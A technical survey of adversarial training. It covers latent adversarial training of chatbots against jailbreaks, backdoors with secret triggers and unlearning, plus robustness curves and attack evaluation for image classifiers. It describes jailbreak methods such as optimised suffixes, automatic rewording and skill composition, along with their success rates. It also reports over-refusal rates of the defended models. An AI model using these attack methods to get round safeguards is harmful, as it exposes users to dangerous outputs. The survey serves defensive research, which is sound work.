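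The account also conflicts with the LAT experiments on which layer to perturb. DeBERTa is an encoder, so the rule presumably implies a late layer, but Casper and colleagues got their best results from layer 3 of 24. For image classifiers the rule implies the first layer, but their ResNet-50 did best with perturbations near the end. Neither network was among the eight that Altinisik and colleagues measured, and the tests used different attacks, so these results don't directly refute the rule. But someone choosing a layer for a new model would still have to try several.

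The account only partly fits decoders. Their low relative dimension in early layers is consistent with the success of LAT at layer 4 of Llama-2. But relative dimension rises with depth, which should make perturbing later layers less useful, so the account doesn't explain why perturbing them as well should help.

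## Latent adversarial training of language models against harmful behaviour

To defend a chatbot against jailbreaks, a developer could collect known ones and train the model to refuse them, but this has the same weakness as training an image classifier on one type of attack. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, tested versions of Zephyr-7B, a small chatbot, on 40 harmful requests. One version had trained on requests followed by an optimised string of characters (a suffix), and another on persuasively reworded requests. These are the attack success rates:

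| Trained on | Suffixes | Rewording | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Suffixes | 0.0% | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| Rewording | 55.0% | 2.5% | 57.5% |

Each version resisted the attack it was trained on but failed more than half the time against the other attack. Finding new prompts during training is also slow, which is another reason to perturb the hidden activations instead.

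### Aiming the perturbation at a harmful answer

In the version of LAT that Casper and colleagues used, the inner attack makes the right answer less likely, whatever the model outputs instead. In a chatbot, the easiest way to do that might be to make the model produce nonsense, and training against nonsense does little for safety. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore aim the perturbation at a specific bad answer. Their data pair each harmful request x with a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The inner attack searches for a perturbation δ, within an L2 limit, that minimises

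L_attack = −log P(r | x, δ) − log(1 − P(c | x, δ))

The first term makes the harmful answer more likely, and the second makes the refusal less likely. The training program then holds δ fixed and updates the weights to minimise

L_model = −log P(c | x, δ) − log(1 − P(r | x, δ)) + L_benign

Suppose the model normally gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.05, and the perturbation changes these to 0.2 and 0.7. (Whole answers have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) The attack's loss falls from 5.30 to 0.58, and the first two terms of the model's loss rise from 0.16 to 2.81.

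Without L_benign, the model could achieve a low training loss by refusing every request. This term uses harmless requests without perturbation. It either trains the model on helpful answers or penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's predictions and those of the original model.

The attack perturbs the activations for the prompt but not those for the answer. It perturbs four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit, which usually gave better results than perturbing a single layer.

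### Resistance to jailbreaks

The jailbreak experiments added targeted LAT to refusal training, which uses the same kind of loss without perturbations. The full method also perturbs the word embeddings. These are results for Llama-3-8B:

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
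| Attack success, plain requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, automatic rewording (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attack success, optimised suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Training used none of these attacks, so this is fairly good evidence that the robustness does not depend on the attack algorithm. The main loss in ordinary ability was 2.6 points on MMLU. LAT took nine times as much computation as refusal training, but an earlier method that trains on optimised suffixes took 6,558 times as much.

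The absolute success rates depend heavily on which program judges the answers. PAIR's success rate against the original model was 8.9% with the first judge and 54.0% with a second, though the two judges ranked the methods similarly. Sheshadri and colleagues also found prompts by hand that got past the trained model.

In their comparison, untargeted LAT damaged general ability less than targeted LAT and was about as robust against most attacks, but much less robust against GCG. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, found a larger gap on Llama 3. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 39.0% of the time against untargeted LAT and 11.3% against targeted LAT. An attack that adapts its prompts to the model succeeded 85.5% and 12.9% of the time, respectively.

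The second of these gains didn't carry over to AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. When the same models faced the same adaptive attack there, it succeeded 77.0% of the time against untargeted LAT and 67.0% against targeted LAT. Robustness on one set of harmful requests can therefore be a poor guide to robustness on another.

### Backdoors with unknown triggers

Sheshadri and colleagues next tested LAT on five language models with backdoors, each of which answered harmful requests whenever a secret keyword appeared. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. The LAT version adds perturbations that push the model towards the harmful answer. In the main experiment, they applied both methods without using the keywords and took the harmful text from a separate data set.

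A reward model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. With the keyword present, four of the models scored between −8.7 and −1.3 after DPO alone, and between 0.0 and 2.8 after DPO with LAT. DPO alone made the fifth model's backdoor stronger. LAT usually lowered MMLU scores by less than a point, although one model trained on guesses at its keyword lost 2.3 points.

This is a better result than Casper and colleagues got with untargeted LAT, which sometimes strengthened trojans. One likely reason is that these backdoors produced the same general kind of harm as the training examples, so the perturbation could target it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models whose hidden bad behaviour survives safety training, but that seems too strong because a developer who doesn't know the hidden behaviour has no examples of it to target.

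### Unlearning

The goal of unlearning is to remove knowledge from a model, not just to stop the model from using it. When latent adversarial training is used for unlearning, the perturbation makes the unwanted text easier for the model to predict, and training makes the model fail to predict that text despite the perturbation.

Zephyr-7B correctly answered 62.5% of a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, reduced this to 37.4%. Adding latent adversarial training (LAT) reduced it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

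Retraining easily restored most of the knowledge. After at most 20 rounds of training on the same two examples, accuracy rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Across the methods and topics tested, retraining without LAT closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model, compared with 59.9% with LAT. LAT makes unlearning harder to reverse, but much of the information evidently stays in the weights. This supports the worry, raised in reply to Jermyn's post, that latent training may hide a flaw without removing it.

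### What targeting gives up

Targeted LAT is attack-agnostic in that it needs no examples of jailbreaks or triggers, but someone has to supply examples of bad answers. Untargeted LAT doesn't need these examples. In most safety training, developers already know which harms matter, so they lose little by targeting them. But LAT was originally meant for failures that nobody has thought of, and targeting helps with those only if they resemble the examples.

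### Locating the activations that carry refusal

Targeted LAT can perturb any of the activations in its chosen layers. LATPC, the method that Yi and colleagues propose, first tries to find the ones that matter most for refusing:

1. Pair 128 harmful requests with 128 harmless ones. At the last token of each prompt, subtract the harmless request's activations from the harmful one's.
2. For each dimension of the layer, compute the mean and variance of these differences.
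3. Keep the k dimensions with the lowest variance.
4. Subtract a multiple of the mean difference from a harmful request's activations in those dimensions, so that the request looks harmless inside the model. Train the model to refuse it anyway.

LATPC drops dimensions whose differences vary widely, but low variance alone is a weak sign that a dimension is critical to safety. A dimension with differences of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 distinguishes harmful requests consistently, while one with −1, 2 and 5 has the same mean but is much less reliable. A dimension with −0.1, 0.0 and 0.1 has the same variance as the first but does not distinguish harmful requests. Robustness was also best when LATPC kept about 80% of the dimensions, so the method seems to filter out noise more than it pinpoints a small weak region.

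LATPC computes its perturbation from a formula instead of running an inner search. The formula is based on the assumption that jailbreaks work by making harmful requests resemble harmless ones, so the training would not cover a jailbreak that worked in some other way.

The second half of the method corrects for over-refusal, a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. While the model runs, a linear classifier at each layer estimates the probability that a request is of this kind. If the probability exceeds a small threshold, the method moves the activations just far enough to bring it down to the threshold. For example, if the classifier's score is 3, its weight vector has length 2 and the threshold is 0.01 (a score of −4.6), the activations move by (3 + 4.6)/2 = 3.8.

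This correction lowered over-refusal on Llama 3 from 52.3% to 36.2%, though the main comparison gives 26.2% for what appears to be the same model. It also cut the adaptive attack's success from 67.9% to 13.8%, which is odd for a step meant to make the model refuse less. Most of LATPC's resistance to that attack on HarmBench therefore comes from the run-time correction, not from adversarial training.

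On Mistral-7B, the correction reduced over-refusal from 83.1% to 45.0% but, as expected, raised the attack's success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%. The classifier is trained to distinguish harmless requests that sound dangerous from other harmless ones, but not to leave truly harmful requests alone.

### Reducing the cost of LAT

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, try to make both halves of LAT cheaper. Their method, LAT-ReFT, freezes the model and trains a small correction to the activations h at one layer:

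Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R define a few directions in the layer. The correction replaces the part of h along those directions with a learned value, Wh + b, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if R picks out the first coordinate of a two-dimensional state, the correction can change only that coordinate.

Correcting only the last token isn't enough, because attention copies information from earlier tokens. If the last token attends to an attacked earlier token with a weight of 0.3, 30% of that token's perturbation still gets through, after a linear transformation. Widening the correction from one token to the last 20 lowered GCG's success rate against a small model from 61% to 26%. Corrections in early or middle layers also worked much better than corrections in late layers, which is consistent with Casper and colleagues' choice of an early layer in their language models.

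The other way to reduce computation is to run the inner attack on a pruned copy of the model. The training program scores each neuron in the feed-forward blocks by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. It removes the lowest-scoring 25%, finds a perturbation using the smaller network, and applies it to the full model. This cut computation by about 20% but raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing half the neurons raised it to 89%. Removing a random 25% raised it to 95%, so it matters which neurons are removed.

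These are results for classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative:

| Model | GCG success, full LAT | GCG success, LAT-ReFT | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14% | 33% | 31% |

The average saving is 29.6%, but the saving was smallest for the largest model, and that model's attack success rate rose more than sevenfold. Peak memory fell by 57–74%, which may be more useful to someone with limited hardware. He, Lin and colleagues didn't test chatbots, so the effect on jailbreaks is unknown.

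### Why perturbed embeddings protect against real prompts

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs a prompt's word embeddings. The perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any words, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help against prompts made of words. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies this question in a much simpler model.

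They replace the chatbot with a one-layer transformer whose attention is linear, and the conversation with a regression problem. The prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where y is an unknown linear function of x, followed by a new input x_q whose y the model must predict. The model first multiplies every input by an embedding matrix. Training perturbs each embedded example by up to ε. At test time, an attacker instead changes the last M original inputs, each by up to ρ. The error under attack is at most

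O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. For a given embedding matrix, a larger ε lowers the bound. Perturbing embeddings in training can therefore protect against changes to the original inputs.

A one-dimensional case shows how. With inputs of variance 1 and a very large number of examples, their solution becomes

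ŷ = σ²/(σ² + ε²) · (average of xᵢyᵢ) · x_q

Without perturbations, the first factor is 1 and the prediction is correct. If σ and ε are both 1, the factor is one half, which halves both the effect of an attacker's changes to the examples and the correct part of the prediction. In this model, robustness comes from responding less to the whole prompt, including its legitimate content.

A larger embedding undoes the protection. If σ is 10 and ε is still 1, the factor is 0.99. The bound doesn't rule this out, and LAT has the same loophole when its perturbation limit doesn't grow with the activations.

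The proof also simplifies the problem by replacing the training loss with an upper bound, starting from specially chosen weights, and requiring embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs. Increasing ε doesn't remove the O(1) term. The theory offers a plausible mechanism, but jailbreaks aren't small numerical changes to regression examples, and the theory can't predict how much protection a real chatbot gets.

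Fu and Wang use the bound to derive ER-CAT, a practical method that penalises variation among the embedding matrix's singular values. Its results are mixed compared with CAT's. On Llama-2-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 23.6% to 15.6%, and answer quality fell slightly. On Vicuna-7B, GCG's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, but the share of answers that a judge preferred to an older model's rose from 36.7% to 65.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from 45.7% to 29.7%.

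The penalty may not have caused these differences. ER-CAT also gave the safety loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in CAT, and changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect. A version with the lower safety weight and no penalty would have been the right control. There is clearer evidence that CAT itself makes a model's answers worse. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the share of preferred answers from 91.0% to 15.8%.

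### MixAT and the success of at least one attack

Dékány and colleagues argue that embedding perturbations around a plain request miss many real jailbreaks, which lie too far from it. For about half of the training batches, their method, MixAT, therefore replaces the original request with a reworded one, x′, and searches for a perturbation around that, giving x̂ = x′ + δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. Training on rewordings and perturbations separately produced a less robust model.

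They also report the at-least-one attack success rate, the share of requests for which any of the attacks works. This is the counterpart of the union accuracy that Dai and colleagues used for images. If three attacks each succeed on 4 of 40 requests, with no overlap, each has a success rate of 10% but the at-least-one rate is 30%. The figures below cover plain requests and six kinds of attack, and are for the most robust version where the experiments included several.

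| Model | No defence | CAT | Targeted LAT | MixAT | MixAT with suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 40.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 75.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | not tested | 7.5% | not tested |

The abstract gives MixAT's rate as below 20% and that of earlier defences as above 50%. This is true of three of these models but not of Llama 3, where the counts are 10 requests for MixAT and 16 for LAT. That LAT figure comes from the model Sheshadri and colleagues released. Dékány and colleagues also trained their own LAT version with the public code, and its rate was 67.5%, so some of MixAT's lead on the other models may reflect the difficulty of tuning LAT.

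The only real attack prompts MixAT trains on are reworded requests, but it also protects against other kinds of attack. It is weakest against suffix attacks, which succeeded 22.5% of the time on Llama 3. Including some suffix attacks in training removed most of this weakness, but training took about eight times as long. Without them, training took 1 hour 40 minutes on one processor, compared with 1 hour 25 minutes for LAT.

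In another experiment, MixAT protected Llama 3 less well when it generated all its adversarial examples before training, as TwinFuzz does. The examples were generated using the original model, and the at-least-one rate rose from 25% to 52.5%.

### Combining the skills behind attacks

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that new jailbreaks are mostly new combinations of old techniques. They analysed 32 papers on attacks from a two-year period, extracted the techniques, or "skills", and compressed them into a small dictionary. A few of these skills were enough to describe most of an attack that hadn't contributed to the dictionary, and the descriptions improved as the dictionary covered more skills.

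Their method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), trains a model on varied combinations of these skills. Even a small dictionary gives many combinations, since 20 skills can form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Dabas and colleagues report substantially better robustness to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, with low over-refusal. They also found that covering more skills mattered more than adding more data.

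ASCoT does not assume that an attacker will combine known skills in a particular way, but it does rely on the attacker using those skills. The evidence for the hypothesis comes from published research, where each paper tends to build on earlier ones. Attackers working outside that literature might use fewer of its techniques.

*Steering Beyond the Support* takes the opposite approach and simulates the activations that jailbreaks produce without using any known strategy.

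### Training without harmful examples

In *Latent Personality Alignment* (LPA), Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) applied LAT to 66 short statements like those in personality questionnaires, without using any harmful requests. The model learns to agree with statements such as "I love to help others" and disagree with those such as "I insult people", while the inner attack pushes it towards the wrong response. Le and colleagues hope that a model with a stable, conscientious character will also refuse harmful requests.

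On Llama 3, this reduced GCG's success from 27% to 0% and PAIR's from 25% to 3%, which was about as effective as targeted LAT. On Llama 2, it reduced GCG's success only from 40% to 34%, while targeted LAT reduced it to 0%. But the Llama 2 model trained with targeted LAT complied with only 13% of harmless requests, compared with 78% for the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 96.2% compliance for their own Llama 2 model trained with LAT, so the two evaluations must differ a great deal.

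*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) kept only undesirable statements, so the correct response is always "I do not agree with this statement". On Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero within 30 training steps, with little loss on standard tests of ability.

The role of personality is less clear. Le and colleagues found that reversing the correct responses left Llama 3 less robust than the original against most attacks, which supports their explanation. But Merzouk and colleagues found that reversed, shuffled and irrelevant statements could all eventually reduce attack success, though they severely damaged the model's ordinary abilities. In their main version, every target sentence also begins with "I do not", so the model may partly be learning to start its answers like refusals. Training it to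 reject false statements about geography with the same sentence would be a simple test of this.

LPA trains without harmful examples, but such examples still influenced the choice of settings. Le and colleagues tuned one version for the lowest attack success rate, and Merzouk and colleagues reported results from the most robust point before the model's ability declined. No one has yet designed an attack against the personality training.

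### Data, new attacks and refusals

LPA needs by far the least data. Merzouk and colleagues report that it uses 75 times less than targeted LAT. They count 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 harmless ones for targeted LAT, so that figure covers only the harmful prompts. If the harmless ones are included, the ratio is about 2,600. LATPC uses 5,000 harmful requests and slightly more harmless ones. MixAT's rewordings cost less than a dollar per training run, while ASCoT depends on a large body of published attacks.

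The meaning of "unseen" attacks also varies between methods. LPA trains on neither the attacks nor the harmful requests. Targeted LAT and LATPC train on harmful requests but not on the attacks, while MixAT trains on harmful requests and one kind of attack. A fixed set of attacks is also a fairly easy test. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, a system trained to discover new strategies succeeded 57% of the time against a model defended with LAT.

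Over-refusal is the hardest cost to compare. In Sheshadri and colleagues' own test, Llama 3 with LAT refused almost no harmless requests, but harder tests give a very different picture. These are the shares of harmless requests that each model refused:

| Test | Original | Targeted LAT | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues, Llama 3 | 10.0% | 44.6% | LATPC: 26.2% or 36.2% |
| Dékány and colleagues, Llama 3 | 2.0% | 36.4% | MixAT: 60.0% |
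| Merzouk and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 53% | 99% | LPA: 66% |
| Le and colleagues | not given | 99.6% | LPA: 97.3% |

Le and colleagues present 97.3% as better calibration than 99.6%, but a model that refuses nearly every dangerous-sounding request will resist most jailbreaks whatever its personality. The 66% that Merzouk and colleagues report is more convincing evidence that LPA distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

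Attack success and over-refusal need to be compared together. On Zephyr-7B, MixAT did better than the most robust LAT model on both. At least one attack succeeded on 15.0% of harmful requests for MixAT and 52.5% for the LAT model, and MixAT refused 26.0% of harmless requests while the LAT model refused 61.6%. On Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT was more robust than LAT but also refused more harmless requests, so the results on those two models don't show which method would be more robust if both refused equally often.

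## Measuring robustness across perturbation strengths

Most of the image results so far give a model's accuracy at one perturbation budget, usually 8/255. A model that scores 50% at that budget might score 45% or 5% at 10/255. We need results at several budgets to judge whether a training method depends on attack strength.

### The robustness curve and its average

A robustness curve plots one model's robust accuracy against the perturbation budget, starting from clean accuracy at a budget of zero. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it through the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each image. If d(x) is the size of that perturbation for image x, and is zero when the model is already wrong, then

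ρ(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε

Suppose five images have d equal to 0, 3, 6, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255. Accuracy is then 80% on clean images, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255, and it reaches zero at 14/255.

For a large network, nobody can exactly compute d, the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. A minimum-norm attack searches for that perturbation but may find a larger one, so the measured accuracy curve is an upper limit on the true curve at every budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that one run of such an attack gives the whole curve, because the tester only has to sort the images by distance. PGD needs a separate run for each budget.

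Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, summarise the curve by its average height from zero to a chosen budget, which they call expected robustness. They estimate it with the trapezoid rule, which joins the measured points with straight lines. Here are two invented models:

| Model | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
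| A | 85% | 74% | 60% | 20% | 62.2% |
| B | 80% | 69% | 55% | 38% | 61.0% |

A's average is (85/2 + 74 + 60 + 20/2) / 3. A has the higher average and leads at the first three budgets, but B is almost twice as accurate at 12/255. Ngnawé and colleagues interpret the average as accuracy when the attack's strength is random. This interpretation suits a mixture of attackers with different limits. But a single attacker with a budget of 12/255 will use all of it if that helps, and B is much better against that attacker.

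The same disagreement occurs in real networks. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned Swin, an image transformer, to recognise dog breeds. One version trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255 throughout, and the other started with clean images and raised the budget gradually. The gradual version had higher average accuracy across perturbation strengths (48.50% compared with 44.17%) but lower accuracy at 4/255 (24.32% compared with 26.89%). Its advantage came from clean images and small perturbations.

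*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) first divides each accuracy by the model's clean accuracy, so that a model doesn't look robust just because its clean accuracy is higher. This reverses the order of the invented models, giving 73% for A and 76% for B. But dividing by clean accuracy also gives a perfect score to a classifier that labels every image "cat", since its accuracy never falls.

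Rankings of real models change with the perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models. Under L2 attacks, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places over the range of budgets, and under L∞ attacks, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. Some movement is inevitable, because rankings at the smallest budgets mostly reflect clean accuracy, and at the largest budgets every model's accuracy is near zero. Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of models whose L∞ curves crossed beyond the standard budget.

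### Test budgets, training budgets and attack steps

A robustness curve plots the accuracy of one fixed model across perturbation budgets. Some experiments, such as You and Lee's with the Quadratic Upper Bound loss, train a separate model for each budget and test it at that budget. Each accuracy then comes from a different model, so the results show how well the training method works as the budget grows.

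Other experiments keep the perturbation budget fixed and increase the number of attack steps. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots these results separately from the robustness curve. In its terms, a defence that fails completely after 100 steps is more resistant than one that fails after 10, although both have a worst-case accuracy of zero. More steps let the attacker search the same ball more thoroughly, so accuracy should level off. If accuracy is still falling at the largest number of steps, the attack hasn't converged and the reported accuracy is too high.

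### Epsilon overfitting

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found in *SORA* that when FGSM training ends in catastrophic overfitting, the network's accuracy under FGSM depends strangely on the test budget. The networks below are PreActResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. N-FGSM, ATAS and SORA are fast methods that use one-step attacks.

| Training | Test attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
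|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 38.17% | 91.33% | 58.07% | 49.33% | 41.18% |
| FGSM | PGD | 0.19% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| ATAS | PGD | 74.26% | 60.83% | 36.61% | 16.59% | 6.21% |
| N-FGSM | PGD | 69.08% | 61.35% | 44.31% | 27.94% | 14.21% |
| SORA | PGD | 68.97% | 62.72% | 43.97% | 28.45% | 14.17% |
| PGD, ten steps | PGD | 70.50% | 63.10% | 45.94% | 30.32% | 16.96% |
| TRADES | PGD | 69.05% | 61.16% | 45.87% | 32.59% | 20.05% |

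The FGSM-trained network scores 91% under FGSM at 5/255 but only 38% at 3/255. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has fitted particular perturbation sizes without becoming robust at any of them. An attacker with a budget of 5/255 can use a perturbation of 3/255, so robust accuracy at 5/255 can't exceed 38%, and PGD shows that it is close to zero.

The cause is that FGSM always moves the same distance. Suppose the loss along FGSM's direction is 0.1 at the clean image, 5 at a distance of 3/255 and 0.05 at 8/255. A step of 8/255 skips the peak and lands where the loss is lower than on the clean image. Training then has almost nothing to correct and leaves the peak in place. Teymourian and colleagues observed this shape in the collapsed networks on three data sets, with a peak in the loss near the image and a flatter region beyond it. Training on points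 past the peak can make this distortion of the loss worse.

### SORA's step size

SORA tries to stop the step at the peak. If g is the loss gradient and p contains its signs, the loss after a step of size α is roughly

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² pᵀHp

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values and H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss curves downwards, the peak is at α* = −‖g‖₁ / pᵀHp. Computing H would take too long, so SORA compares the slope before and after the step. In a quadratic the slope changes at a constant rate. If a share r of the original slope remains after a step of α, the slope reaches zero at

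α* = α / (1 − r)

For example, if half the slope remains after a step of 4/255, the peak is at 8/255. If the slope has fully reversed after a step of 8/255 (r = −1), the peak is at 4/255, so the step was twice as long as it should have been. If the slope hasn't fallen at all, SORA uses the largest step it allows.

In practice, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and limits α* to twice the budget. It takes r from a running average over earlier batches, using gradients that training computes anyway, so the estimate adds almost no computation. Each colour value then gets its own random step between zero and α*.

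SORA adds these steps to a random start and doesn't clip the result back into the ball, so with a budget of 8/255, a colour value can change by up to 24/255 in training. N-FGSM has the same limit because it combines larger noise with a smaller step. Training on some perturbations larger than the nominal budget may help both methods at the larger test budgets.

The adaptive part of SORA hardly matters on CIFAR-10. α* stayed at its maximum except in a few early batches, and the SORA-trained network's accuracy under PGD attack was within 1.4 points of N-FGSM's at all five budgets in the table. Ten-step PGD training, which takes longer, did slightly better than both at every budget.

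The adaptive step matters much more on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colon tissue. SORA's accuracy under PGD was 45.56% with the adaptive step and 17.23% without it. Removing the random sampling of step sizes while keeping the random start left accuracy at 45.35%, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that varied step sizes prevent the collapse.

Under AutoAttack, SORA had 35.54% accuracy on PathMNIST and N-FGSM had 1.90%. But Teymourian and colleagues tuned SORA on PathMNIST, while N-FGSM used settings recommended for other data. When they searched for better settings for N-FGSM, it reached 37.08% under PGD. ELLE, a slower method that penalises curvature in the loss, reached 44.21% under PGD, nearly as good as SORA.

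They also trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each of four budgets:

| Method | Accuracy | Trained at 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORA | Clean | 87.85% | 79.90% | 72.18% | 67.66% |
| SORA | PGD | 66.86% | 48.64% | 37.32% | 27.12% |
| N-FGSM | Clean | 87.40% | 79.05% | 69.36% | 61.20% |
| N-FGSM | PGD | 66.44% | 48.73% | 37.54% | 29.23% |
| ATAS | PGD | 61.53% | 41.91% | 12.08% | 8.86% |

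The paper doesn't give the test budgets, but each network was probably tested at its training budget. Linear interpolation between the earlier SORA results at 5/255 and 9/255 gives 48.7% at 8/255, which matches the 48.64% here. Unlike ATAS, SORA doesn't collapse at large budgets. At 16/255 it keeps more clean accuracy than N-FGSM but is slightly less robust.

The two tables together allow the test of budget independence described earlier, which compares a model with others trained at the tested budgets. By the same straight-line estimate, the SORA network trained at 8/255 would score about 32% at 12/255 and 18% at 16/255, while the networks trained at those budgets scored 37% and 27%. SORA therefore prevents one severe failure at particular perturbation sizes, but its robustness still depends on the training budget. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023)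 describes this dependence, a broader kind of overfitting, as a general risk of adversarial training.

### A method that helps most at small budgets

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested their models at perturbation strengths of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Their method leaves the important parts of each training image unperturbed, on the premise that ordinary adversarial training destroys fragile details useful for classification, such as the markings on a bird.

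A person or another network first marks the important pixels. The automatic version ranks pixels by gradient size and keeps the smallest set that accounts for half the total. The training program runs PGD as usual, then sets the perturbation to zero on the marked pixels. At test time, the attacker may change every pixel.

These are AutoAttack results for a WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with automatic marking:

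| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.85% | 80.07% | 75.96% | 66.31% | 45.52% |
| Salient information preserving | 86.07% | 81.26% | 75.73% | 63.04% | 36.50% |

The curves cross just below 2/255. The average from 0 to 8/255, computed with the trapezoid rule, is 65.7% for PGD training and 62.5% for the new method. Weighting the five columns equally would halve the gap, because three of them cover only the first quarter of the range.

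With a ResNet-18, the new method beat the PGD baseline at every budget, but that baseline had only 28.40% accuracy at 8/255, about 20 points below Gao and colleagues' PGD baseline with the same network design. This comparison is therefore weak evidence for the new method. On photographs of 200 bird species, manual marking gave more robustness at 4/255 than automatic marking (24.56% compared with 16.69% for a DenseNet) but lower clean accuracy.

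Redgrave and Czajka argue that small perturbations are more dangerous because people don't notice them. They asked 330 people whether bird photographs had been altered. Participants mostly missed changes of 1/255, usually noticed changes of 4/255, and noticed changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time. This is a sensible reason to give small perturbations more weight if a person checks the images, but it doesn't apply to fully automatic systems, where nobody would see the larger perturbations either. The participants had also seen examples and were looking for alterations, so people doing their ordinary work would probably notice fewer.

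### What AutoAttack does

At any budget, a measured accuracy is only as good as the attack. PGD can fail because of a badly chosen step size or a loss with tiny gradients, and a researcher testing their own defence has little incentive to fix this. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices. The current version runs four attacks with fixed settings:

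1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It reduces the step size when progress stalls and continues from the best point found so far.
2. Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, which changes random square patches and uses only the model's output scores, with up to 5,000 queries.

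The DLR loss divides the gap between two logits by the spread among the largest ones. In its simplest form, logits of 8, 5 and 2 give (8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = 0.5. Multiplying all three by 10 still gives 0.5, so scaling up the logits doesn't weaken an attack that uses this loss. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, and FAB often works when gradient masking makes PGD fail.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four of its attacks. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, they measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

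AutoAttack can still miss errors. Scionis and colleagues combined minimum-norm attacks, allowing 12,000 passes through the model per image, and compared the combination with AutoAttack on 13 models. At the standard L2 budgets, the combination lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. For one ImageNet model, accuracy was 15.5% under the combination and 20.3% under AutoAttack. At the standard L∞ budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points. All of the combined attacks follow gradients, so the combination isn't a safe replacement for AutoAttack when a model might be masking its gradients.

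### Adaptive attacks and signs of gradient masking

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. For example, an attacker can calculate gradients as if rounding pixel values changed nothing, or average gradients over many draws if the defence adds random noise. AutoAttack can't make such adjustments because it uses the same settings for every model. The most robust model in *VanillaBench* lost its lead once an attack accounted for the operation added after training.

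AutoAttack is usually a good test of methods that change only how the network trains. Methods that also act at run time, such as Chen and colleagues' self-healing networks, need to be tested with an adaptive attack.

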